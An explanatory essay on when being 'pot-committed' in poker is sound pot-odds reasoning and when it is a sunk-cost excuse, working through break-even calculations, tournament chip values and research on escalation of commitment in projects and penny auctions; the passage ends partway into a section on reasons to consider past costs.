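# "Pot-committed": sound pot odds or a sunk-cost excuse?

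## How pot odds can make folding a mistake

"Pot-committed" is a poker term for a player who has so much to win, and so little left to pay, that folding would be a mistake. Players also use it loosely for someone who has put in so many chips that folding feels impossible. The strict meaning depends on a calculation about the rest of the hand and the loose one on what the player has already spent, so a player can be pot-committed in either sense without the other. People make the same kind of claim about failing projects and the race to build advanced AI, so it helps to know exactly when the poker version is true.

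The pot is all the money bet so far in a hand, and the winner takes it regardless of who put it in. A player's stack is the chips they have left to bet. A player facing a bet can call (match it and stay in), raise (make it larger), or fold (give up the hand and any claim on the pot). In Texas hold'em, the best-known form of poker, each player gets two private cards and the dealer turns up five shared ones: three together (the flop), then a fourth (the turn), then a fifth (the river). Players bet before the flop and again after each of these stages. Small compulsory bets, called blinds and antes, start the pot. In no-limit games, a player can bet their whole stack at any time, which is called going all in. No player can lose more in a hand than the chips they started it with.

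Chips in the pot no longer belong to the player who bet them. They are a sunk cost, a past cost that no present choice can recover. The player may still win them, but the opponent may win them on the same terms. Treating a sunk cost as itself a reason to continue is the sunk-cost fallacy.

Poker writers define commitment differently. In *Committed to Your Hand*, Ciaffone (2007) called players committed when they have put in so many chips that they must put in the rest. In *Being Pot-Committed*, Ciaffone (2008) used the term for a player who will see the hand through regardless of the opponent's bets or the cards to come. Little (2019), in *Feeling Pot Committed*, used the first definition and added that most players apply it wrongly. In the sound sense, a player is pot-committed when the chance of winning is above the break-even probability for putting in the whole remaining stack.

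### The calculation

The expected value of a choice is its average result, with each outcome weighted by its probability. Let P be the pot, including the bet the player now faces, and let C be the price of a call. The comparison of P with C is the pot odds. If p is the chance of winning and no betting follows, a call wins P with probability p and loses C the rest of the time, so its expected value is pP − (1 − p)C. Folding wins and loses nothing from this point on. Calling is therefore better than folding when

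p > C / (P + C)

The right-hand side, the call divided by the pot after the call, is the break-even probability. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Basic Strategy*, a set of slides from a poker theory course, gives the same test.

The Poker Bank's online guide *Pot Committed* gives an example in which two players start a hand with $200 each. By the turn, the pot is $300 and each player has $50 left. One of them bets that $50. The other must now pay $50 to win $350, so calling breaks even with a 12.5% chance of winning (50/400). A player with a 20% chance should call, because the call earns 0.2 × $350 − 0.8 × $50, or $30 on average. With a 10% chance, the same call loses $10 on average, so the player should fold, even with three quarters of their stack already in the pot.

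According to the guide, players are committed when their pot odds are "greater than" their odds of winning. This is correct if both figures are expressed as odds against. For example, pot odds of 7 to 1 are greater than the 4 to 1 odds against a player with a 20% chance of winning. In percentages the comparison reverses, and the pot odds of 12.5% must be smaller than the 20% chance of winning.

Calling is still $30 better on average if the player counts from the start of the hand. The player has already paid $150, so folding ends the hand at a loss of $150, and calling with a 20% chance of winning ends it at an average loss of $120. The earlier payment is included in both figures, so it doesn't affect the difference between them.

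Now suppose strangers had put in the whole $300 and left, and the player had paid nothing. The call still costs $50 to win $350, so the break-even probability is still 12.5%. Diane McHaffie made this point in a 2004 lesson for Poker1, a poker-teaching site: what matters is that the money is in the pot, regardless of who put it there.

Suppose instead that the player has again put in $150 and the pot is again $300, but both players began with deeper stacks and the opponent bets $500. The player must now pay $500 to win $800, so the break-even probability rises to 500/1,300, or 38.5%, even though the player has put in the same amount as before. If the bet is still $50 but the pot is only $100, the player must pay $50 to win $150 and needs a 25% chance of winning. Money already put in affects the decision only through the size of the pot.

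A call can therefore be correct even if it usually loses. In limit poker, where the rules cap each bet and pots grow large relative to the bets, Poker1's *For Jan Bowman* says that most calls are correct even though most lose.

A player can calculate the price of a call exactly but usually has to estimate the chance of winning. Occasionally that chance can be roughly counted too. In one hand from the MIT slides, a player holds two hearts and sees two more on the flop, so any of the nine remaining hearts would complete a flush (five cards of one suit). With two cards to come, a heart arrives a little more than a third of the time. The opponent goes all in for $370 into a pot of $380, which makes the break-even probability 370/1,120, or 33%. Calling is therefore slightly better than folding, assuming the player always wins with a flush and always loses without one.

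More often the player has to guess what the opponent holds. In *Commitment*, a column for the poker magazine Card Player, Matt Matros described a player who raises to 600 before the flop with an ace and a two and then faces an all-in bet of 2,000. Calling costs 1,400 to win 2,925, so the player must win 32.4% of the time to break even. The ace and two win 34.4% of the time against an opponent who would make that bet with a fairly wide set of hands, but only 26.6% against one who would do it only with a pair of nines or better, or an ace with a king or queen. The pot odds are the same in both cases, so whether to call depends on which kind of opponent the player thinks this is.

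Matros suggested as a guideline that a player who has already bet voluntarily and faces a single all-in opponent should usually call at pot odds of 2 to 1 or better before the flop, and 5 to 1 or better after it. The thresholds differ because hands are seldom hopeless before the flop. Even a king and a two of the same suit beat a pair of aces about 15% of the time. But after a flop of queen, seven and four, a pair of jacks has only an 8.8% chance against a king and queen, and 0.1% against three queens. Ciaffone went further, arguing that the 2-to-1 rule applies to almost any hand and opponent because players with short stacks go all in with weaker cards than their reputations suggest. Matros's example of the ace and two shows that this can be badly wrong against an opponent the player can read well.

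### Planning before the money goes in

*Professional No-Limit Hold 'em*, a 2007 strategy book by Matt Flynn, Sunny Mehta and Ed Miller, contains the best-known rule of thumb about commitment, which is that a player should not put in a third of a stack and then fold. If two players start with $100 each and both put in $34, the pot is $68 and each has $66 left. When one bets the $66, the other must call $66 to win $134, so calling breaks even with a 33% chance of winning (66/200).

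When two players have equal stacks and nobody else has contributed, an all-in call always produces a pot of two full stacks, so the break-even probability is half the share of the stack that remains. It is 33% with two thirds left, 25% with half left, and 12.5% with a quarter left, as in the $200 hand. It falls steadily, with no sudden change at one third. This also explains why "most of my chips are in" so often leads to the right call, because in that setting the chips a player has put in are a good measure of the pot. They are no longer a good measure when other people have supplied the money or the stacks are deep, and they never measure the chance of winning.

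The rule is mostly a warning about the earlier bet. According to *Commitment Issues* (2008), a reader's blog notes on the book, if calling with the last two thirds would be a mistake, then putting in the first third probably was too. In the $200 hand, for example, the player with a 20% chance was right to call but still lost $120 on average over the whole hand. If the player could have foreseen that 20% chance, the mistake was betting the first $150, which was not a sunk cost until it was bet.

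A hand from one of Ciaffone's clients shows how much the size of an early bet can matter. The client had 30,000 tournament chips, raised to 10,000 before the flop with an ace and a ten, and faced an all-in reraise. Calling cost 20,000 to win 43,600, so the client needed a 31% chance of winning to break even. Ciaffone put the client's chances at around 30% against the strong hands the opponent might hold, and thought there was perhaps a 30% chance that the opponent held something weaker, so the call was clear, though it lost to a pair of queens. But Ciaffone questioned the raise to 10,000. After a raise to 7,000, calling the same reraise would have cost 23,000 to win 40,600, which requires a 36% chance of winning, and Ciaffone was willing to fold there. The other sensible choice was to go all in at once, when the opponents could still fold.

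The same book introduced the stack-to-pot ratio to help players plan for such situations before the big bets start. The Poker Bank's *Stack To Pot Ratio (SPR)* defines it as the effective stack divided by the pot on the flop. The effective stack is the smaller of the two players' stacks, since neither can win or lose more than that against the other. If the ratio is S, an all-in call has a break-even probability of S/(1 + 2S). Jeff Hwang's *Pot-Limit Omaha* column in Card Player gives this probability as 33.3% at a ratio of 1 and 25% at 0.5. At a ratio of 10 it is about 48%, close to an even bet, because the pot is small compared with what the players are about to risk.

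The book's advice is to make a commitment plan once about 10% of the smaller stack is in, because pots grow quickly. If two players have each put in $10 of $100, the pot is $20, and one bet of that size, with a call, brings each of them to $30. In an example from the book, quoted by a Poker Chip Forum poster called MoscowRadio, everyone has $500. A player with a pair of kings raises to $15 and gets two callers, then bets $45 on the flop and gets one caller. On the turn the opponent bets $125. Calling would put more than a third of the player's stack in the pot, with a hand that is probably best now but probably beaten if all the money goes in. The book's remedy is to raise to $30 at the start, which cuts the stack-to-pot ratio on the flop from 10.3 to 5.1, low enough to commit with kings.

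MoscowRadio objected that an unusually large raise reveals the hand and loses more when the opponent has three of a kind. A blog review of the book, *Professional No-Limit Hold 'Em* (2007), made the more basic complaint that a favourable ratio makes a hand easier to play but not necessarily more profitable. That seems right, because a bigger early raise lowers the chance of winning needed to break even on the last call only because the player has already put in more money, and that extra money has to be worth betting at the time.

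### Players still to act, and tournaments

The inequality assumes that the call ends the betting and that the player has one opponent to beat. If chips remain behind, later bets can add to the cost or to the winnings, which is why the sound sense of "pot-committed" refers to the whole remaining stack. Players still to act can also change the odds. In an example from Poker Railbird's *The Trifecta of Misguided Thinking in Poker*, the pot is $300, an opponent goes all in for $150, and the next player has $150 left. Against one opponent, the break-even probability is 25%. If a third player also calls, the final pot is $750 and the break-even probability drops to 20%, but the player has to beat two hands. A player with a 28% chance of beating one of them may have well under a 20% chance of beating both.

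Tournaments change what chips are worth. In a cash game, a $5 chip is worth $5. In a tournament, prizes depend on finishing place, and even the winner, who ends up with every chip, usually gets only part of the prize money. In an example from an MIT OpenCourseWare lecture, four players remain with equal stacks, and the top three will win $1,000, $600 and $400. Each stack is worth $500. A player who goes all in against another and wins doubles their chips but adds only $266 to their stack's value. The rest of the loser's $500 passes to the two players who stayed out. Risking $500 to gain $266 requires about a 65% chance of winning to break even, compared with 50% for the same bet in a cash game.

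Those values come from the Independent Chip Model, the standard method for converting tournament chips into money. It sets each player's chance of finishing first equal to their share of the chips, then removes the winner and repeats the step for each later place. Gilbert (2009), in *The Independent Chip Model and Risk Aversion*, proved that under this model, a bet against one opponent that is fair in chips lowers a player's expected prize money if someone still in the tournament will finish with less than second prize. There is no such loss in a winner-take-all event, and the result may not hold when three or more players are in the bet. The theorem doesn't rule out calling into a large pot, which is usually better than a fair bet, but it does mean the player needs a better chance of winning than C/(P + C).

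In a tournament, a call that gains chips on average can still lose money. The MIT OpenCourseWare lecture gives the example of a tournament with ten equal stacks left and nine identical prizes of $10,000, so each player's position is worth about $9,000. A player with a pair of kings faces an all-in bet from an opponent who could hold anything. The kings win 82% of the time, and calling gains 1,600 chips on average. But an 82% chance of $10,000 is worth only $8,200, so the player should fold the kings, and would have to fold even aces.

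The Independent Chip Model (ICM) is an approximation. Li and Huang (2026), in *ICM Out! Better Tournament Strategy from Computed Continuations, vs. Solvers and LLMs*, computed the value of every position in a simplified three-player tournament with a $1,000,000 prize pool, where players can only go all in or fold. With equal stacks, ICM values each seat at $333,333. The computed values ran from $322,973 for the player who owes the largest compulsory bet to $341,568 for the one who owes none, and a strategy built on them earned an average of $214 more per hand than one built on ICM. A tournament player deciding whether to call is therefore comparing two estimates, the chance of winning and the break-even probability.

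## When "pot-committed" is an excuse at the poker table

Players who use "pot-committed" as an excuse usually look at how much of their stack is already in the pot and never estimate their chance of winning. Some published definitions encourage this. The Poker Bank quotes, but rejects, a definition in which players should call "because the majority of their chips are already invested within the pot". According to Card Player's *The MAW Bet* (short for "might as well"), you are pot-committed "usually because most of your chips are already in the ...".

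The example in that column is sounder than its definition. In it, a player in pot-limit Omaha, a relative of hold'em, bets most of their chips on the best possible straight, and then the last card makes a flush or a full house possible. If the opponent bets, the player has to call, because the pot is large and the opponent may be bluffing or overrating a worse hand. It is right to weigh the size of the pot against the chance that the opponent has a worse hand, but calling "just in case" of a bluff doesn't establish how often the opponent would be bluffing.

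The Poker Bank gives an example of what goes wrong without that estimate. A player has put $999 of a $1,000 stack into the pot and holds a full house. The opponent turns over a royal flush, the best hand in poker, and bets the last $1. Calling costs $1 to win $1,999, so it breaks even with a 0.05% chance of winning. The player's chance is zero, so the call loses $1, and it would still lose $1 if the player had put in $999,999. Earlier bets can bring the break-even probability close to zero but never to zero, so a player who can't win is never pot-committed.

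Opponents seldom show their cards, so deciding whether a call is a mistake requires a judgment about what they hold. In a hand from Little, a player holds a seven and a four, and the shared cards on the river are an ace, a four, a two, a seven and a king, giving the player two pair. The player bets 3,000 into a pot of 4,000, and the opponent goes all in for 4,400. Calling costs 1,400 to win 11,400, which requires an 11% chance of winning. But Little assumes that this opponent never bluffs and never raises with anything weaker than an ace and a two, which makes a better two pair. On that assumption, the player has no chance of winning and should fold. According to Little, amateurs call every time and claim that they were pot-committed.

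The low price is part of the evidence against calling. An opponent who raises while offering such good odds must expect a call, and so probably has a very strong hand. Yet Little would probably call if a 5% chance of winning were enough to break even, because an opponent who has already bet almost all their chips might put in the last few with a weaker hand. The size of the bet can therefore change the chance of winning as well as the pot odds.

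Little's other example is less clear-cut. A player has a pair of aces with a ten on the turn, bets 2,000 into a pot of 4,000, and faces a raise to 4,000. Calling costs 2,000 to win 10,000, so the player needs to win 17% of the time to break even. Against a cautious opponent who would raise only with an ace and a king or better, Little puts the player's chance of winning at about 9%. The call loses about 920 chips on average, even before any betting on the river.

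### Getting the chance wrong

A player who mistakes that 9% chance for 20% will do the pot-odds calculation correctly and still make a bad call. Most hands allow this kind of mistake. With Matros's ace and two, for instance, calling was right against a loose opponent and wrong against a selective one, so a player who wanted to call could justify it by deciding that the opponent was loose.

In a column for Card Player, the poker author Daniel Kimberg described how an earlier bet might create that wish. Kimberg posted a compulsory blind bet, got a king and a ten, and saw four players call. The flop came queen, nine, eight, and Kimberg folded. A few minutes later the same cards came up in the same position, but Kimberg had put in the same amount voluntarily, by calling. On the same flop, Kimberg paid to see another card, hoping for a jack to complete a straight, and gave up on the turn. Kimberg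 admitted that these hands are caricatures, but they stand for many real ones.

The pot and the amount already paid are the same in both hands, so neither can explain the difference. Kimberg's explanation was that after a voluntary bet, winning the pot starts to seem like the only way to prove the bet was right. This is a mistake, because a good bet can lose, but it may not feel like a mistake to the player. An unconscious wish to stay in might show up only as a slightly higher estimate of the chance that a play will work, and the player could give respectable reasons for every call.

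Some experimental evidence links past spending to higher estimates of success. Arkes and Blumer (1985), in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, asked students to imagine running an airline that had spent $10 million on a plane that radar could not detect. With the project 90% complete, a rival began selling a faster and cheaper one. Of 48 students, 41 would have spent the last 10% of the budget to finish. Only 10 of 60 would have spent $1 million on the same idea if the company had not started. When Arkes and Blumer asked other students for the plane's chance of financial success, the average answer was 41% for the nearly finished project and 34% for the one not yet begun.

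Some of the gap between the groups could be the equivalent of good pot odds. Students with a nearly finished project could get a $10 million plane for another $1 million, while the others would get only a $1 million plane for that money. To check whether the cheap plane had put people off, Arkes and Blumer raised the new project's budget to $10 million, and again 10 of 60 said yes. But that change also made the decision ten times as expensive, so neither version offered people without a sunk cost the same plane for the same remaining price.

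Their experiment with theater tickets avoids this problem. They randomly assigned season-ticket buyers to pay the full $15 or get a discount of $2 or $7. Over the first half of the season, people who had paid full price used 4.11 tickets on average, compared with 3.32 and 3.29 in the discount groups. The plays were the same for everyone, and the money was spent whether or not they attended. The difference was modest, though, and in the second half of the season the groups no longer differed significantly.

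It is less clear whether inflated estimates cause people to continue. Arkes and Blumer left open whether the higher estimate led to the decision or followed from it. In *The Role of Probability of Success Estimates in the Sunk Cost Effect*, Arkes and Hutzel (2000) reused the radar-proof plane scenario and told some participants that a reliable marketing department put the plane's chance of success at 34%. Even so, 26 of the 37 with a sunk cost chose to invest, compared with 11 of the 38 without one. The gap was about as large among participants who were given no figure. In another experiment, with 230 participants, the average estimate was 57% among those who gave it after deciding whether to invest and 50% among those who gave it before.

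Arkes and Hutzel concluded that people raise their estimates mainly to justify a decision they have already made, and that correcting the estimates is therefore unlikely to change the decision. That counts against Kimberg's guess that the bias works through the estimate. But correcting the estimate may help more in poker. The airline scenario gave no payoffs, so people couldn't work out from a 34% chance whether to stop. A poker player knows the cost of calling and the size of the pot, so an honest estimate made before the decision is enough to settle whether to call.

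Knowing about sunk costs may not stop players from being swayed by them. Arkes and Blumer asked students to imagine that they had bought a $100 ski trip and a $50 one for the same weekend, and expected to enjoy the cheaper one more. About a third chose the more expensive trip, and the share was almost the same among students who had just covered sunk costs in an economics course. Kimberg also doubted that awareness of such biases gave much protection, and suggested a test for close decisions. The player imagines having just walked into the cardroom and being offered the chance to join the hand at this point, with these cards, for the price of the bet, then decides whether to accept.

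The test works because a newcomer sees the same pot but has no earlier bet to justify. A newcomer would gladly pay $50 for a 20% chance at $350, as in the $200 hand described earlier, but would not pay $1 to play a full house against an exposed royal flush. However, a newcomer knows nothing about the people at the table, such as which player is angry and betting wildly, or which has reason to think a bluff would work. Kimberg thought it better to consider those facts deliberately than to leave them to intuition, and reserved the test for when bias seemed likely.

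### Testing it with real money

The best-known studies of how players respond to losses in real poker games are about chasing losses from one contest to the next, while a claim to be pot-committed concerns money that the player can still win. Smith, Levere and Kurtzman (2009), in *Poker Player Behavior After Big Wins and Big Losses*, found that experienced players typically play less cautiously after losing a big pot. The money lost is no longer in the pot when the next hand begins, so it can't improve the odds of a call. Lambrecht (2023), in *Skill-Related Differences in Reference-Dependent Stopping*, studied whether frequent players of two-person online tournaments started another match, against a new opponent, when they were ahead or behind. Most showed no clear pattern, but among those who did, stronger players tended to carry on when behind and stop when ahead.

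In *Exploring the determinants of reinvestment decisions*, Doerflinger, Martiny-Huenger and Gollwitzer (2023) built a simplified game in which the money was still at stake and the chance of winning could be calculated. Participants played a version of hold'em against a computer, paying points to reveal the shared cards one at a time. If they paid to the end and won, they got back twice what they had bet, and if they lost, they got nothing. They could quit at any stage and keep the points they had not yet bet. The computer didn't bluff or choose its bets, so participants only had to judge the cards. Their points determined a cash bonus.

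In some hands participants made the earlier bets themselves, and in others the computer made them with the participants' points. Doerflinger and colleagues could then compare hands with the same chance of winning and the same amount already bet that differed only in who had decided to bet it. The design grew out of research on failing business projects, in which Barry Staw found in 1976 that people put more money into a failing choice if they had made it themselves.

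Experiment 1 had 51 participants, each playing 100 hands. They were more likely to continue after their own bets than after the computer's, and the gap was wider when the hand was likely to lose. But participants knew the computer bet at random, so they might just have distrusted those hands. The value of an early bet also depended on what participants would do later, so the researchers couldn't say exactly when continuing was a mistake.

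They fixed both problems in experiments 2 and 3, which had 49 and 80 participants. Participants started each hand with 150 points and three shared cards showing. The first bet was 50 points and revealed the fourth card. The participant then chose whether to bet the other 100 points, which revealed the last card and decided the hand. In a third of the hands, the participant made the first bet. In another third, a random adviser bet half the time regardless of the cards. In the rest, an optimal adviser bet only when the participant was more likely to win or tie than to lose. Both advisers were computer programs, and participants knew which was which. If an adviser declined to bet, the hand didn't count.

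The rules give an exact threshold for the final decision. Quitting kept 100 points. Staying paid 300 points for a win and nothing for a loss, so with a chance of winning p it was worth 300p on average (leaving out ties, which were rare). Staying was better when

300p > 100, or p > 1/3

Now take away the first bet. A participant who put in only the 100 points would get 200 for a win, so staying would be better when

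200p > 100, or p > 1/2

With a 40% chance of winning, for example, staying is worth 120 points after the first bet, more than the 100 from quitting. Without the first bet, staying would be worth only 80. Past money legitimately affects the decision here because the first 50 points added 100 to what the participant could win, their own 50 and a matching 50. That lowered the chance of winning needed to justify staying from one half to one third.

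The threshold was one third whether the participant or one of the two advisers had made the first bet. Yet at the same chance of winning, how often participants stayed varied with who had made that bet, so they were not considering only the odds.

Doerflinger and colleagues reported the differences as odds ratios, where the odds are the chance of staying divided by the chance of quitting. An odds ratio above 1 means people were more likely to stay.

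| Comparison | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Own first bet, against the random adviser's | 5.87 | 2.69 |
| Optimal adviser's first bet, against the random adviser's | 1.67 | 1.45 |
| Hand the participant had said they would bet on, against one they had not | 3.46 | 2.10 |
| Results described as losses, against gains | not tested | 1.72 |

If a participant stayed half the time after the random adviser's bet, the top row's odds ratios of 5.87 and 2.69 would mean staying 85% and 73% of the time, respectively, after their own bet. Participants also stayed more often after their own bets than after the optimal adviser's, which is harder to defend because they knew the optimal adviser bet only on favorable hands.

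One possible explanation is that people bet on hands they like and go on liking them. To check this, the researchers showed participants every opening position before the game and asked whether they would bet on it. People were more likely to stay in hands they had said they would bet on, but having made the first bet still had an effect after the researchers controlled for those preferences. But a yes-or-no answer is a rough measure. Participants never saw the probabilities, and someone who misread a weak hand as a strong one might bet on it twice for that reason alone. The advisers' hands would include fewer such misreadings, so part of the effect could come from errors made before the first bet.

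Having made the first bet themselves made people more likely to stay with good hands as well as bad ones. This lost them points when the chance of winning was below one third and earned them points when it was above. Participants also quit good hands too early, even when they were very unlikely to lose, and they did so more often when an adviser had made the first bet. Participants who took over an adviser's hand were in much the same position as the newcomer in Kimberg's test. They were less likely to stay with bad hands but gave up too many good ones, which suggests that imagining oneself as a newcomer doesn't replace working out the odds.

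The loss-framing result comes from experiment 3. Half the participants started with nothing and gained up to 300 points per hand, while the others started with 27,000 points and lost up to 300 per hand. The final payments were identical. People stayed more often when the results were described as losses. Prospect theory predicts this because it holds that people take more risks to avoid a loss than to make a gain. Staying more often helped in good hands and hurt in bad ones, so it had no significant effect on the expected value of their decisions. The framing effect appeared mainly in hands that an adviser had started. The evidence for it is weaker than the evidence for the effect of making the first bet, because it only just reached statistical significance.

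These experiments used very low stakes (100 points in experiment 3 were worth two pence), and the participants were not selected for poker experience. An earlier paid experiment by Negrini and colleagues found no effect of responsibility, but its participants didn't know the cost or the odds when they first invested. Doerflinger and colleagues' test is more relevant to poker because poker players can see the price and at least estimate the odds.

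In experiment 1, participants could make up to five bets, of 10, 20, 40, 80 and 160 points, and they became less likely to continue as the number of earlier bets rose. This doesn't fit the simplest account of sunk costs, in which every chip a player puts in makes it harder to quit. But quitting more often could be sensible, because each bet was twice as large as the last and the extra cards made it clearer which hands were losing. Any pull from points already spent was too weak to outweigh these changes, but the result doesn't show that there was none. As in Kimberg's two hands, choosing to put the money in made a difference. When the odds and the number of earlier bets were the same, people were more likely to continue if they had made those bets themselves.

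## Escalation of commitment: from the poker hand to the failing project

In the 1976 experiment behind Doerflinger and colleagues' card game, organizational psychologist Barry Staw asked 240 business students to play an executive at a company whose income was falling. The company had $10 million to spend on developing either its consumer products or its industrial products. Some students made the choice themselves, and others read that someone else had made it. They then saw five years of results, which showed either that the chosen division had recovered while the other kept losing money, or the reverse. The students then divided another $20 million between the two divisions.

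Students who had made the first choice and then got bad news gave the chosen division about $13 million on average. The other three groups gave it between about $8 million and $9.5 million. Staw called this escalation of commitment, which means putting more into a course of action after learning that it is failing. The case didn't include enough information to work out the best split of the money, and a struggling division might have needed more of it, but who made the first choice should not have mattered. Staw explained the result as self-justification, in which people responsible for a bad result spend more in the hope of proving their decision right.

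Attempts to repeat the experiment have had mixed results. Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (2021), in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, gave 365 people a Polish translation of Staw's case. Participants gave more to successful divisions than to failing ones, and it made no difference who had chosen them. Unlike Staw, the researchers did not ask those who made the first choice to write a brief justification of it, a step that may have strengthened his students' wish to defend that choice. FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, an entry in an online record of replications, lists this study as a failed replication and a 2022 one as mixed. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025) reported partial support for Staw.

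### Other explanations

Even if the effect is real, managers may be gambling to erase a loss, as prospect theory would predict, rather than justifying themselves. But a new manager would see the same losses, so prospect theory explains the effect of responsibility only if losses feel worse to the person who caused them.

A simpler explanation is that the groups disagreed about the divisions from the start. Students who chose the consumer division presumably thought it was better, while many of those who read about someone else's choice would have preferred the other division. Doerflinger and colleagues' results suggest that prior preference isn't the whole explanation.

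Managers may also continue because stopping would make them look bad. In experiments with 2,754 American adults, Umphres (2020) found that observers rated decision makers as more competent, warm and confident if they escalated after an earlier investment. Without an earlier investment, the pattern reversed. Observers also rewarded escalation when real money was at stake. A manager who expects this reaction may be acting sensibly in their own interest by continuing, even if the company loses money.

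Self-justification also has trouble explaining why people honor other people's sunk costs. Olivola (2018), in *The Interpersonal Sunk-Cost Effect*, found that people were more likely to say they would go on eating a bland cake if someone else had put time, effort and money into it, even though they had no decision of their own to defend. The preprint *Behavioral Evidence for Waste-Free, Personal and Interpersonal, Sunk Cost Effects* tested actual behavior instead of survey answers and reported a similar effect. If people treat others' investments as their own, Staw's two groups might behave alike. That can't explain Białek and colleagues' result, though, because their participants didn't favor failing divisions in either group.

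Sleesman, Conlon, McNamara and Miles reviewed research on escalation in a 2012 meta-analysis, *Cleaning Up the Big Muddy*. As Gwern Branwen summarizes it in the essay *Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?*, escalation has several causes, including protecting one's image, conflicts between managers' interests and their employers', and a lack of information or alternatives. Teaching managers about sunk costs would not remove most of these. Changing the rules can also have side effects. Branwen describes a bank where some loan officers evaded a new policy meant to stop them from escalating, although the results still seem to have improved overall.

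### Tests with real stakes

Staw's students were dividing imaginary money. In *Still in Search of the Sunk Cost Bias*, Negrini, Riedl and Wibral (2020) ran a laboratory version in which people made an initial investment and then decided whether to pay more to continue. The researchers varied the size of the first investment and who was responsible for it. People who had paid more at the start were less likely to continue, the reverse of the usual effect. The same participants showed the standard sunk-cost effect when they answered hypothetical questions, so the reversal is unlikely to come from having recruited unusually rational people. The difference suggests that answers to imaginary cases are a poor guide to what people do with money.

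Other paid experiments have found the usual effect. Ronayne, Sgroi and Tuckwell (2021), in *Evaluating the Sunk Cost Effect*, had people earn a lottery ticket by working on a task, then offered to exchange it for one that was plainly better. 23% kept the ticket they had worked for. Some may have valued it more because they already owned it, but the researchers estimated that ownership explained only about a third of the effect.

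*To the Depths of the Sunk Cost* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Ichiba and Stalinski, 2025) reports a very small effect in a much larger sample. The researchers sold 1,806 people entry to an online counting task and, after each person had agreed to buy, randomly set the price at $0.50, $1.50 or $2.50. Everyone knew the possible prices in advance, so a high price couldn't suggest a better task. The researchers consider that possibility a weakness of Arkes and Blumer's theater experiment. Paying $2 more made people spend about 1.1 minutes longer on a task that lasted 14 minutes on average, a result of borderline statistical significance.

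The same researchers varied how long YouTube users had to wait before they could skip an advertisement. On average, people who had to wait 10 seconds didn't watch more of the video than people who could skip at once, and more of them left before the video started. Requiring a larger investment can thus drive people away before they feel committed.

### When a failing project is worth finishing

These experiments test whether past spending changes what people do. A manager also needs to know what to do, and the poker calculation can't answer that without changes. Chips already bet are still in the pot to be won, whereas money spent on a project is gone unless it left something useful, such as a half-built factory or a working design.

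Let p be the project's chance of success, V its value if it succeeds, R the remaining cost, and E the exit value, which is what the organization keeps or can do instead if it stops now. If failure leaves nothing of value, the organization should continue when

pV − R > E

A poker call is a special case. The prize V is the pot after the call (P + C), the remaining cost R is the call (C), and the exit value of folding is zero. The rule then becomes p(P + C) − C > 0, the break-even test for a call.

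Suppose a company has spent $80 million of a $100 million budget. Finishing will cost the remaining $20 million and has a 50% chance of producing something worth $60 million. If the company stops, it can sell the equipment for $5 million. Continuing has an expected value of 0.5 × $60 million − $20 million, or $10 million, so the company should finish rather than stop and take the $5 million.

Now suppose a rival releases a similar product and halves the value of success to $30 million. Continuing is worth 0.5 × $30 million − $20 million, or −$5 million, so the company should stop and take the $5 million. It has still spent $80 million, or 80% of its budget, but this is irrelevant to the decision.

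In the original case, the company would have been wrong to start. With the same chance of success, spending the full $100 million for a possible $60 million loses $70 million on average. But once the company has spent $80 million, its average total loss is still $70 million if it finishes, compared with $75 million if it stops. Asking "would we start this today?" can therefore give the wrong answer. Kimberg's newcomer test works better, as long as the newcomer pays only the remaining cost and gives up the exit value.

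A project's remaining cost is usually less certain than the price of a call. If the project would be worth $60 million and has a one-in-two chance of success, finishing is better only while the remaining cost is below $25 million. An overrun of just over $5 million on the $20 million estimate would reverse the decision. The $80 million already spent doesn't guarantee that only $20 million of work remains.

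A manager, though, can often pay for part of a project and then reconsider. Suppose the first $5 million of the remaining $20 million would pay for a test that shows whether the product will work. If it will, the company spends the other $15 million and gets $60 million, a gain of $45 million. If it won't, the company stops and gets $5 million, assuming the equipment has kept its value. The average of these is $25 million, or $20 million after paying for the test, which is twice the average gain from promising to finish regardless.

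### Contests with no limit on the cost

Small further payments can be dangerous when a rival is making them too. The economist Martin Shubik described the best-known example, the dollar auction, in 1971. Two people bid for a dollar. The higher bidder wins it, but both must pay their last bid.

Suppose bids rise by 10 cents at a time. One player bids 10 cents, hoping to make 90, and the other bids 20 cents, hoping to make 80. Once the bids reach 50 and 60 cents, the seller is certain to collect more than a dollar. When they reach 90 cents and $1, the player who is behind would lose 90 cents by stopping but only 10 cents by bidding $1.10 and winning. The other player then faces a loss of $1, and could reduce it to 20 cents by winning at $1.20.

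Each new bid is 20 cents more than the bidder's own last one, so the bidder risks another 20 cents for a chance at a dollar. Considered alone, that raise is worth making if the rival has more than a 20% chance of quitting in response, whether the bidding is at 50 cents or $5. Unlike a cheap call into a large pot, which it can resemble, the raise adds nothing to the prize, because the bids go to the seller. It also doesn't end the contest, whereas calling an all-in bet does. A poker player's stack limits the loss, but two players in the dollar auction can keep making cheap raises until one gives up.

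A long auction doesn't prove that either player committed the sunk-cost fallacy. *The Sunk-Cost Fallacy in Penny Auctions* (Augenblick, 2016) explains that two rational players can keep bidding if each quits just often enough for the other's next bid to break even on average. To find evidence of the fallacy, a researcher would need to see bids that lose money on average, and lose more as the bidder's costs rise.

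Augenblick looked for this pattern in records from Swoopo, an online penny-auction company. Each bid cost a nonrefundable 75 cents and added a little time to a clock. The last bidder before the clock ran out won the item and also paid its listed price, which usually rose by a penny with every bid. Across 166,000 auctions, the company's average profit margin was over 50%. In more than 2,000 auctions for cash, it took in an average of 204% of the prize's face value. Yet it lost money on more than half of its auctions and made its profits on those that ran long.

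Late in an auction, a 75-cent bid returned only 18 to 24 cents on average. A taste for risk or for winning could explain why people overbid, but wouldn't by itself explain why their bids got worse as an auction went on. Augenblick also followed individual users across auctions and found that they were less likely to leave an auction as they spent more in it. Money they had recently spent in other auctions had very little effect. The effect of spending in the same auction fell almost to zero among the most experienced users, who made slightly more than they spent.

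This is stronger evidence of costly escalation than a hypothetical business case, since people were losing their own money. But Augenblick didn't assign the costs at random. Comparing the same person across auctions controls for lasting differences between people, though someone who especially wanted one camera might both spend more on it and be slower to give up. Augenblick's estimates also indicated that a taste for risk and the pleasure of winning played some part.

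### Reasons to consider past costs

Some writers argue that people are often right to consider past costs. Their reasons fit the project rule if past spending changes the chance of success, the value of success, the remaining cost or the exit value.

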